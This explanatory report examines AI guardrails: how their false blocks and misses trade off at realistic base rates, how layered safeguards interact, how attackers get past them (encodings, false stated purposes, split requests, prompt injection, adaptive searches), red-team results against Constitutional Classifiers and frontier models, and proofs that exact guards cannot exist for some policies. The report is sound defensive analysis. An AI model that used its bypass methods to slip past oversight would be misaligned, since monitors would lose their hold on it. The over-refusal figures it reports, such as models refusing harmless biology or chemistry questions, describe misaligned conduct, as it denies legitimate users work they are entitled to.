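The step-by-step version fits the hypothesis. It had half as many misses as the version with definitions, but nearly four times as many false blocks, and it took more than four times as long on the harmless sets. The version with definitions fits less well, because it had fewer than half the misses of the basic version while raising the rate of false blocks by about one percentage point.

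Unit 42's results also count against a strict trade-off. The second platform stopped 112 of 123 jailbreaks and the third stopped 114, but the third wrongly blocked more than twenty times as many harmless prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar result for language models' own refusals. Across 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

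A developer who can adjust only the threshold of one guardrail faces a trade-off between blocking harmless content and missing harmful content. Better instructions or a better guardrail product can sometimes reduce one error with little increase in the other.

### When forbidden requests are rare

Even a low false block rate produces many false blocks when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

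| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks are correct, or 8.7%. In general, if p is the harmful share of requests, r the share of those that the guardrail catches and f the false block rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

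This does not show up in a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With p = 0.5, 99% of the same guardrail's blocks would be correct.

For half the blocks to be correct at p = 0.001, the false block rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. To show with 95% confidence that a guardrail meets that limit, a tester would need to run about 3,150 harmless prompts without one false block. XSTest has less than a twelfth as many harmless prompts.

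The 50 misses are also hard to find. They make up about one in 20,000 of the passed requests, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of those at random has only a 5% chance of finding any. Annoyed users will tell the service about false blocks, but it may not know how many harmful requests it misses.

A person could check every block before it takes effect. At two minutes each, 10,940 blocks would take about 365 hours. Published error rates can leave out this work, as *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows. It evaluates a defence for a common standard that connects models to tools. One configuration sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer. If these referrals count as blocks, the false block rate was 11.70% and the defence caught 94.77% of attacks. If they don't, the figures for the same run were 1.51% and 0.80%.

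### Adding a second guardrail

Suppose the service adds a second guardrail with the same error rates and blocks whatever either one flags. A harmful request then gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which leaves two or three misses. If both miss the same requests, all 50 still get through.

Real guardrails usually fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

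P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The same formula gives the probability that both wrongly flag a harmless request. The combined rate is the sum of the two false block rates minus this probability.

| Correlation of errors | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 19,880 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 14,935 |
| 1 | 50 | 9,990 |

If two guardrails make independent errors, using both nearly doubles the number of false blocks and lowers the share of blocks that are correct from 8.7% to 4.8%. Their misses can also be more or less correlated than their false blocks. In the worst case, they miss the same harmful requests but block different harmless ones, so the second guardrail adds almost 10,000 false blocks and no protection.

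The second guardrail could instead check only the requests that the first one flags, and the system would block a request only if both flagged it. If their errors were independent, about 100 false blocks would remain, and 90% of all blocks would be correct. But misses would rise from 50 to about 98, because a harmful request would get through if either guardrail missed it.

These calculations assume that each guardrail behaves the same in combination as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Without safeguards, the model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With one guard model added, the system refused 26, and with all seven safeguards it refused 83. If the safeguards had erred independently, it would have refused 81. The full system refused 23 prompts that were answered when each safeguard was used alone. This happened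 because some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affects what the others check. The full system also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench.

Few developers would choose that combination, and Vicuna is far weaker than current models, so 83% is not a forecast for a commercial service. But the result does mean that developers have to test the assembled system, because testing the parts separately can't reveal such interactions.

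A guardrail can also catch requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that these make up most of what monitors catch. Where that holds, a guardrail's catch rate overstates how much harm it prevents.

### Why test scores look better than performance in use

Developers often train and test a guardrail on material from the same source, as Meta did with Llama Guard. The Alibaba group trained the version of PGuard that accepts images on 78,247 examples from the SPA-VL collection, then used that collection as one of its tests. One variant had an F1 score of 0.814 on SPA-VL and 0.448 on UnsafeBench. The shared source probably explains only part of the gap, because a rival guardrail, HiddenDetect, also did much worse on UnsafeBench.

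Test results also depend on which harmless prompts the tester picks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports how much more often two text guardrails blocked harmful prompts than harmless ones. The differences were 87 and 80 percentage points with ordinary harmless prompts, but 22 and 71 points with difficult ones. Because the harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, the false block rate must have been higher on the difficult prompts, by 65 points for the first guardrail and 9 for the second.

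A threshold that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their safeguards, a classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to block 1% of 805 general instructions. When they tried it on the 100 harmless prompts, refusals rose from 8 to 26.

Most tests use single messages, so they don't show how errors add up over a conversation. If a service checks all 40 messages in a 20-exchange conversation and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false block, about a third of harmless conversations will have at least one. Guardrails can also miss harmful content in long texts. In tests by Kuamr and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.835 on SAGE and 0.432 on a set of very long prompts, but the long prompts were jailbreaks, so length may not be the only reason for the lower score.

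The policy can change while the guardrail stays the same. In the example above, suppose the service forbids a new kind of request that makes up another 0.1% of traffic. The old guardrail flags about 1% of these by accident. Its catch rate falls from 95% to 48%, but its score on the old test set doesn't change.

Users' requests also change, and software can monitor for this. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests such a monitor on four classifiers, including Llama Guard. The monitor raised an alarm after a change in 91.5% of 800 trials, and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of the matching trials without a change. An alarm means that the old error rates may no longer apply, but measuring the new ones still requires fresh labels.

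### Specialists and speakers of other languages

An average false block rate can hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's guardrails wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, so Anthropic's researchers attribute the errors mainly to the classifiers' limited capability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) claims that a newer version meets the false-block limits for commercial use and suggests that training data closer to real traffic could improve it further.

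Biologists face similar obstacles. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how language models screen 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of the harmless ones and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A biologist gets no answer whether the model or a separate guardrail refuses, but these figures are for the models as Anthropic serves them and don't measure a separate guardrail.

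Specialist material can cause misses as well. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The five guard models in the first table had F1 scores between 0.036 and 0.210 on its biology questions, but between 0.884 and 0.951 on the biology prompts in another set, SOSBench. Part of this gap reflects policy, because a company may reasonably decide to permit an exam question about a virus.

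In Unit 42's tests, the first two platforms' input guardrails wrongly blocked seven prompts, all of them code reviews. Security researchers are probably wrongly blocked more often than other programmers, since they study code that attacks computers, but Unit 42 did not test their requests separately.

There is less evidence about medical users. Kumar and colleagues expect guardrails to misjudge medical and legal discussions that share words with harmful ones, but they don't report separate scores for medical prompts. A guardrail's policy can also cause problems. PGuard's policy forbids dangerous advice on treatment or medication from anyone without professional qualifications, but a nurse and a layperson may type the same question about a dose, and the guardrail can't distinguish between them.

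A guardrail's accuracy can also depend on the language. WildGuard averaged an F1 score of 0.810 on the Alibaba group's main sets of user prompts, but it scored 0.726 on PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages, and 0.589 on RTP-LX, which covers 12. Qwen3Guard scored 0.865 and 0.877 on those two sets, so a guardrail doesn't have to get worse outside English. Scores on both sets are averages across languages, so a guardrail with a high score may still work badly in some of them. It can also work badly on a dialect if a word that is ordinary for the dialect's speakers appears in the training data mostly as an insult.

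You also can't tell from an F1 score whether a guardrail mostly misses forbidden prompts or mostly blocks allowed ones in a badly covered language. A score of 0.589 could mean that the guardrail has a precision of 0.9 but misses 56% of forbidden prompts, which gives speakers of that language little protection, or that it has a recall of 0.9 but 56% of its blocks are wrong.

The overall false block rate can be low even when the rate for one kind of request is high. Suppose 2% of a service's requests are advanced chemistry questions, which have a false block rate of 26%, and the rate for everything else is 0.5%. The overall rate is then about 1%. If the errors are independent, a chemist who asks ten such questions in a day has a 95% chance of at least one false block that day.

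## How are guardrails bypassed, and how far does hardening help?

A guardrail's error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how it performs against an attacker, who looks for inputs it misses and reuses them.

Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail passes the exchange and the model produces the forbidden content. An attacker therefore has to disguise a request enough that the guardrail misjudges it, but not so heavily that the model can't answer it.

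### Weaknesses in the check

Many attacks change the form of a request but leave its meaning recoverable, for instance by translating it, encoding it or replacing revealing words. Nobody can give a classifier labelled examples of every form a request might take. The main model has learned many languages and codes from far more text, so it can often answer a request unlike anything in the guardrail's training data. The model's own safety training has similar gaps. Wang and colleagues cite research that found it less robust in languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Attackers can also disguise the answer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers got models to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, and a guardrail that checked only the answer couldn't determine what those words stood for.

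Other attacks leave the request readable but supply a false reason for it, such as fiction or research. They work because many policies depend on purpose, and a guardrail can't check whether the stated purpose is true. A guardrail that ignores all stated purposes blocks genuine novelists and toxicologists. A false reason also affects the main model, because it is trained to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful ones. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five lightweight defences on small open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The defences reduced simple attacks, but long prompts full of reasoning consistently got past them. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest, drawing on earlier research, that a long text dilutes the model's attention to the harmful part and that models tend to continue a text coherently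 rather than refuse.

An attacker can also split a harmful request into harmless parts and spread them over several messages or one long document. Even a guardrail that checks the whole conversation may not detect that the parts are harmful together. If the attacker puts the parts in separate conversations, or sends them to different companies, no single conversation contains the whole request.

Attackers can also exploit the difference in size between a guardrail and the model it guards. Developers often make the guardrail much smaller to limit the cost of checking so much traffic, and the larger model can then handle material that the guardrail can't. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an attacker who converses with a model in a language or encoding that the monitoring model doesn't understand. Upgrading the main model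 can therefore weaken the protection if the guardrail stays the same. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so better models don't automatically make up for weak guardrails.

An attacker can steer a guardrail that is itself a language model by planting instructions in the text it checks. Small classifiers don't follow instructions, but an attacker can search for wording that either kind of guardrail scores as less harmful. This also affects research, because many researchers use a language model to count successful attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attacks can fool these automatic judges, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

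### Why models confuse data with instructions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens. Chat software adds special tokens to show whether each part of a prompt comes from the developer, the user or the model. Training makes the model more likely to follow text after some of these tokens than after others, but this is a learned tendency, and any part of the prompt can influence the output.

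The programmer Simon Willison (2026), summarising research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, writes that models can't reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted user text, and that the style of a passage appears to affect which of the two they treat it as. An attacker can imitate the style of privileged text even when he can't forge the markers that identify it.

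Developers can't stop prompt injection by training a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users want it to follow some of them. For example, a user may ask an assistant to work through the to-do list in an email. That list differs from an attack in who wrote it and what the user intended, and the text alone may not show either.

A guardrail that screens documents has the same difficulty. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, many successful injections looked like routine office procedure, such as a formality to complete before the user's task. A detector can't flag those without also flagging many genuine documents. Official testers have also used this weakness against a commercial product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation took control of ChatGPT Agent sessions about half the time by combining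 an injection with conventional software flaws.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it. But developers often use the same attacks to build the defence, so the test overstates how well the defence works. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead studies the defence and revises the attack after each failure.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried this on twelve published defences. Attackers' reported success rates against most of them had originally been near zero. The automated attacks repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored how well each worked and used the best to produce new candidates. More than 500 people also took part in an online red-teaming competition.

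| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text is trusted | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model against injections | 96% |
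| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | detect attacks with a separate classifier | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | detects attacks with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | tests whether the input disrupts a secret task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The last six defences are guardrails in the sense used here, and the others change the model or its instructions. Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. On one public test set, their success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against their defence. Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack on guardrails that check whole conversations did about as well as these.

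The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure as far as possible and the procedures differ. They also made the attacker's task easier by giving the automated search the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service might hide, and setting no tight limit on computing. The experiment therefore shows that someone can break these defences, but not how hard that would be for an outsider.

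The human results make it harder to dismiss the findings on those grounds. People broke every defence they tried, even with limited information and feedback. On a selected set of tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on each task. The human result pools all participants, so an individual would have done worse.

Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors "a useful—but limited—component" of a defence and consider them worth using against unsophisticated attackers. When testers fail to break a defence, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. For some policies, there are proofs that a bypass must exist.

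### A small chance, many times

An attacker can afford to fail often. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
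| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a developer cuts a guardrail's miss rate to a tenth, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get the same result. That matters to an attacker who types each attempt, but much less to one who automates them.

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), an article about the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection when the attacker has ten attempts. Independent attempts with a 6.7% chance each would produce the same rate. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model failed at some point, and if each harmful behaviour came from one attempt, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded.

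Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Repeating nearly the same text gains an attacker little, which is probably why the strictest guardrail in Jawad and colleagues' test held up so well against repeated attempts. But an attacker who learns from failures has better odds on later attempts than on the first.

The most valuable result of such a search is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden requests in some domain. Whoever finds one can then ask as many questions as they like without searching again.

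### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, and has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has one classifier that checks the input and another that checks the output as the model writes it. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a constitution, which is a written description of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. It can respond to a new threat by changing the constitution and generating more examples.

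That system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic. AISI says that people found only one fully successful attack against it in more than 3,700 hours of red-teaming.

Further testing by Anthropic found that attackers could get past its defenses either by scattering a request through a long, harmless context for the model to reassemble or by having the model answer in disguised language. These methods also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. Anthropic's researchers infer from the difference that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

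They closed the gaps by replacing both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt that led to it. A code word is easier to recognise when the classifier also has the text that defines it. The new classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair, so the researchers added a smaller first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to it.

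In the latest version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple trained classifier that uses activations from all the layers of the guarded model. In Anthropic's example, which uses Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training the probe was difficult because each label applied to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. A dangerous answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. The researchers first averaged the probe's raw score, w·v + b, over the latest 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each position t. They then weighted the training error at each position by

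weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ),

where the sum covers all scored positions and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. They set τ to 1. Harmless openings get little weight, while a confident false alarm gets a lot. That suits a guardrail on streamed text, where one alarm stops the rest of the answer.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange. The system then adds the two scores, as they were before conversion to probabilities, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. The combination did better than either check alone. On attacks collected from red-teamers, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe added more new information than a second classifier would have.

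*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons, and an attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
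| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in extra compute. If the older design in this table added the same 23% as the 2025 system, the latest one adds less than 1%. The probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier that uses more compute.

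The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but its own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month in which Anthropic ran the classifiers on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what they would have refused. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so 0.05% isn't exactly a false block rate.

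The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest system and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The rate of high-risk attacks fell from about 19 per million queries with the older design to 5 per million. But even at the older rate, 198,000 independent queries would have had about a 12% chance of producing at most one high-risk attack. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

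The bug-bounty results for the version with two separate classifiers were also incomplete. Bounty participants found no attack that got the model to answer every question, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers using only feedback on whether each input was blocked. Thousands of hours of human testing had not shown how quickly a different search method might succeed.

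### How long experts need

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of biological misuse safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but over 7 hours, about forty times as long, to develop the new attack that the later one required. The finished attacks worked about equally well, and by the time the report was published, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

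The figures since then concern cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. AISI also reportedly found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The source for this is *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's safety documentation by the security company Penligent.

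AISI finds that biological requests are among the best defended, and that the same model is often much easier to break on other subjects, so the drop from 7 hours in the earlier report to 6 in 2026 doesn't mean that safeguards have got worse. Expert hours also leave out the work done by computers. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes AISI's experts using a program to send a chatbot thousands of questions until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

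Developers also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years on a single processor, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, fixes it and tests again. AISI still found attacks before launch, so the search had not caught them all.

Less skilled attackers have a harder time with the best-defended models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from an AI security nonprofit, describes a test based on more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model, and called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal attack cost about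 $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so finding one by this method would cost more than $14,200. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 are consistent with this, because AISI's experts could develop new attacks and tested versions from before the final fixes.

### What a higher attack cost buys

Making an attack take hours instead of minutes stops people who would only copy a known method. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. For a service that mostly faces curious or opportunistic users, the extra time may prevent most of the misuse.

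Hardening can also give governments and companies more time to prepare for dangerous abilities. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so a dangerous ability that only the leading models have today will probably become cheap and widely available. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders learn of an ability and when malicious users can easily get it. Strong safeguards on the leading models can lengthen that period.

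A long search also gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. AISI's automated attack is hard to stop in any single exchange, but AISI notes that it triggers many flags while it searches. Suppose a service suspends an account after five flags, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure triggers a flag. An attacker then has about a 5% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and needs about 20 accounts on average. But the chemist in the earlier example, a legitimate user with ten questions a day and a 26% false block rate, would have a 9% chance of suspension on the first day.

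Hardening protects less once attackers share jailbreaks. If an expert charges £200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours to develop costs £1,400, but a hundred people who split the cost pay £14 each. How much use they get from it depends on how soon the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak.

Attackers can also choose their target. If several models can give the help they want, they only need to break the cheapest one, so guardrails that cost $14,200 to bypass at one company do little to stop someone who can get the same answer elsewhere for $58. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without a separate guardrail, and the developer can't repair copies that users already have.

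A higher cost also doesn't limit the damage from an attack that succeeds. If a prompt injection that costs £1,400 lets a thief transfer £10,000, a guardrail that made the attack five times as expensive would still leave him £3,000 ahead. Limiting the assistant's transfers to £100 would make the attack unprofitable at either price, provided that he can't repeat it cheaply.

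## Can a perfect guardrail exist?

A perfect guardrail would stop every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. Whether one can exist depends on the policy it has to enforce. A competent programmer can write one in an afternoon for a list of banned phrases, but for some other policies, no amount of engineering or computing power will produce one.

### The guard theorem

Amer and colleagues prove this using three definitions. A *generator* is a program that takes a prompt and a seed (the numbers that determine its random choices) and always produces a finite string of characters. A *policy* is a set of forbidden strings. A *guard* is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns "block" or "pass" in finite time. A word list, a classifier or a second language model can all be guards.

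A policy is decidable if some algorithm gives the right verdict on every string in finite time, however slowly. The theorem is that if the generator can produce every possible string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

One half is easy. If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can run that algorithm on each output and block whatever it finds to be forbidden. For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard. They can use it to decide the policy for any string w:

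1. List all pairs of prompts and seeds, shortest first, and run the generator on each until it produces w. The search must end, because the generator can produce every string.
2. Give the guard the prompt from that pair, together with w.
3. Accept the guard's verdict, which must be right because w is a genuine output for that prompt and the guard is exact.

These steps work for every string, so they are an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm can exist, the exact guard can't exist either.

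Every guard for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many strings. If it misjudged only 500, a programmer could add a list of 500 corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any finite number of errors. A guard that makes no errors of one kind, whether missed violations or wrongful blocks, must therefore make infinitely many of the other.

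If a policy is undecidable, any guard that uses random coin tosses but always finishes will be wrong at least half the time on some output. If it were right more than half the time on every output, a slower program could go through every possible sequence of tosses, work out the probability of each verdict and return the more likely one. That program would be an exact guard, which can't exist for an undecidable policy.

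Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can determine from an arbitrary guard's code whether the guard stops every forbidden string. The developer of a particular guard may still be able to prove that it does.

The paper is a preprint, but the main proof is short enough to check by hand, and Amer and colleagues present their results as consequences of much older theorems.

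### Which policies are decidable?

Lists of banned phrases are decidable, and so are some rules that depend on context, such as one that forbids "bomb" unless "disposal" immediately follows. Rules about nested structure, such as matching every opening bracket with a closing one, need more memory but are also decidable, so all these policies have exact guards.

No exact guard exists for a policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one. The sentences may use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". One of them is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody knows whether it is true. With an exact guard, an algorithm could list all the true sentences and no false ones by going through every sentence in order and keeping those the guard passes. But the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician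 Kurt Gödel published in 1931, implies that no algorithm can produce such a list.

Some policies about falsehoods are still decidable. A guard can check any single calculation, such as 17 × 23 = 391. An algorithm can even decide whether any sentence about whole numbers is true, if the sentence uses addition but not multiplication. The difficulty comes from sentences that combine both operations and make claims about infinitely many numbers.

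Programs are the most practical case, because language models now write a lot of code. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the code of another program, checks whether that program halts when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt.

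For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P silently and then deletes every file on the computer. The new program deletes the files if and only if P halts. A guard that could always tell from the code whether a program deletes files would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. Rice's theorem is about the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without returning a result. Amer and colleagues therefore prove a version about actions. Any policy that judges programs only by their actions, and forbids some programs but not others, is undecidable.

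*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so every feasible test run looks harmless, but nobody can certify the program without proving the conjecture.

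A guard can confirm that a program is harmful by running it until it does harm. It has no equivalent way to confirm that a program is harmless, because the next step might always do harm. Some policies are even harder to check. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it is given, and proves that no procedure can confirm every program that complies and that none can confirm every program that doesn't. When one of the two reports stops growing, an observer can't tell whether it is finished or just slow.

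The programs that a guard wrongly excludes needn't be long or unusual. Suppose a gatekeeper certifies programs as safe under a set of rules that never certify an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and takes an unsafe action if it finds one. The rules can't certify this program, because it would then find the certificate and act unsafely. So it searches forever and does no harm. It is only slightly longer than the program that checks the certificates.

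These results are about judging a program before it runs. Amer and colleagues also prove that an action monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes each action in time to stop it.

Chatbots mostly write for people, and the mathematics is less useful there. Amer and colleagues prove that no exact guard exists for messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but only for a recipient who can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do that, and Amer and colleagues state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

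Nobody has therefore proved that a policy against bomb-making instructions is undecidable. That question applies only once the policy's wording defines a specific set of strings. A ban on every text that names one of fifty chemicals is decidable, but it also forbids a lot of chemistry homework. The policy's writers may instead forbid every text that would help a malicious reader, which describes what they want but doesn't yet define a set that any program could check.

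### Limits on length, time and average error

Real services limit the length of each answer, so the theorem's assumption that every string is possible doesn't hold. The number of possible answers is then finite, so an exact guard always exists. It can be a program that checks each answer against a stored list of forbidden ones. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of exactly 1,000 tokens, so nobody could store such a list for an arbitrary policy.

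Someone would also have to work out what belongs on the list. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a maximum length and produce the exact guard for strings up to that length. With such an algorithm, anyone could decide the policy for any string by producing the guard for its length and running it on the string. The proof doesn't rule out that some particular system has an exact guard that needs little compute.

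If outputs can be any length, preventing a few of them doesn't make an exact guard possible. The impossibility holds as long as the generator can still produce the programs that the proof needs, such as "run P, then delete every file" for every program P.

A time limit also makes policies about programs decidable. If a policy forbids opening the safe within the first T steps, a guard can run each program for T steps and check whether it opens the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct guard can be much faster in the worst case. He constructs a program that runs the guard on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "pass" and does nothing if it is "block". If the guard finishes well before step T, its verdict is wrong. An always-correct guard must therefore run for roughly T steps on this program, about as long as it would take to run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment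 where it can do no damage.

The program's code grows only with the logarithm of T, so a short program can require a very long check. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different states, and a guard that is always correct may need on the order of that many steps. A faster guard has to leave some programs undecided or get some wrong. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases come from adversaries and are rare among ordinary programs.

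The guard theorem also gives no minimum for the average error, because it counts strings regardless of how often each one occurs. If a service's outputs follow a fixed distribution, some finite set of strings accounts for all but a millionth of them. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in that set never lets a forbidden output through, and the chance that it wrongly blocks an output is below one in a million. Such a guard exists for every policy, even an undecidable one.

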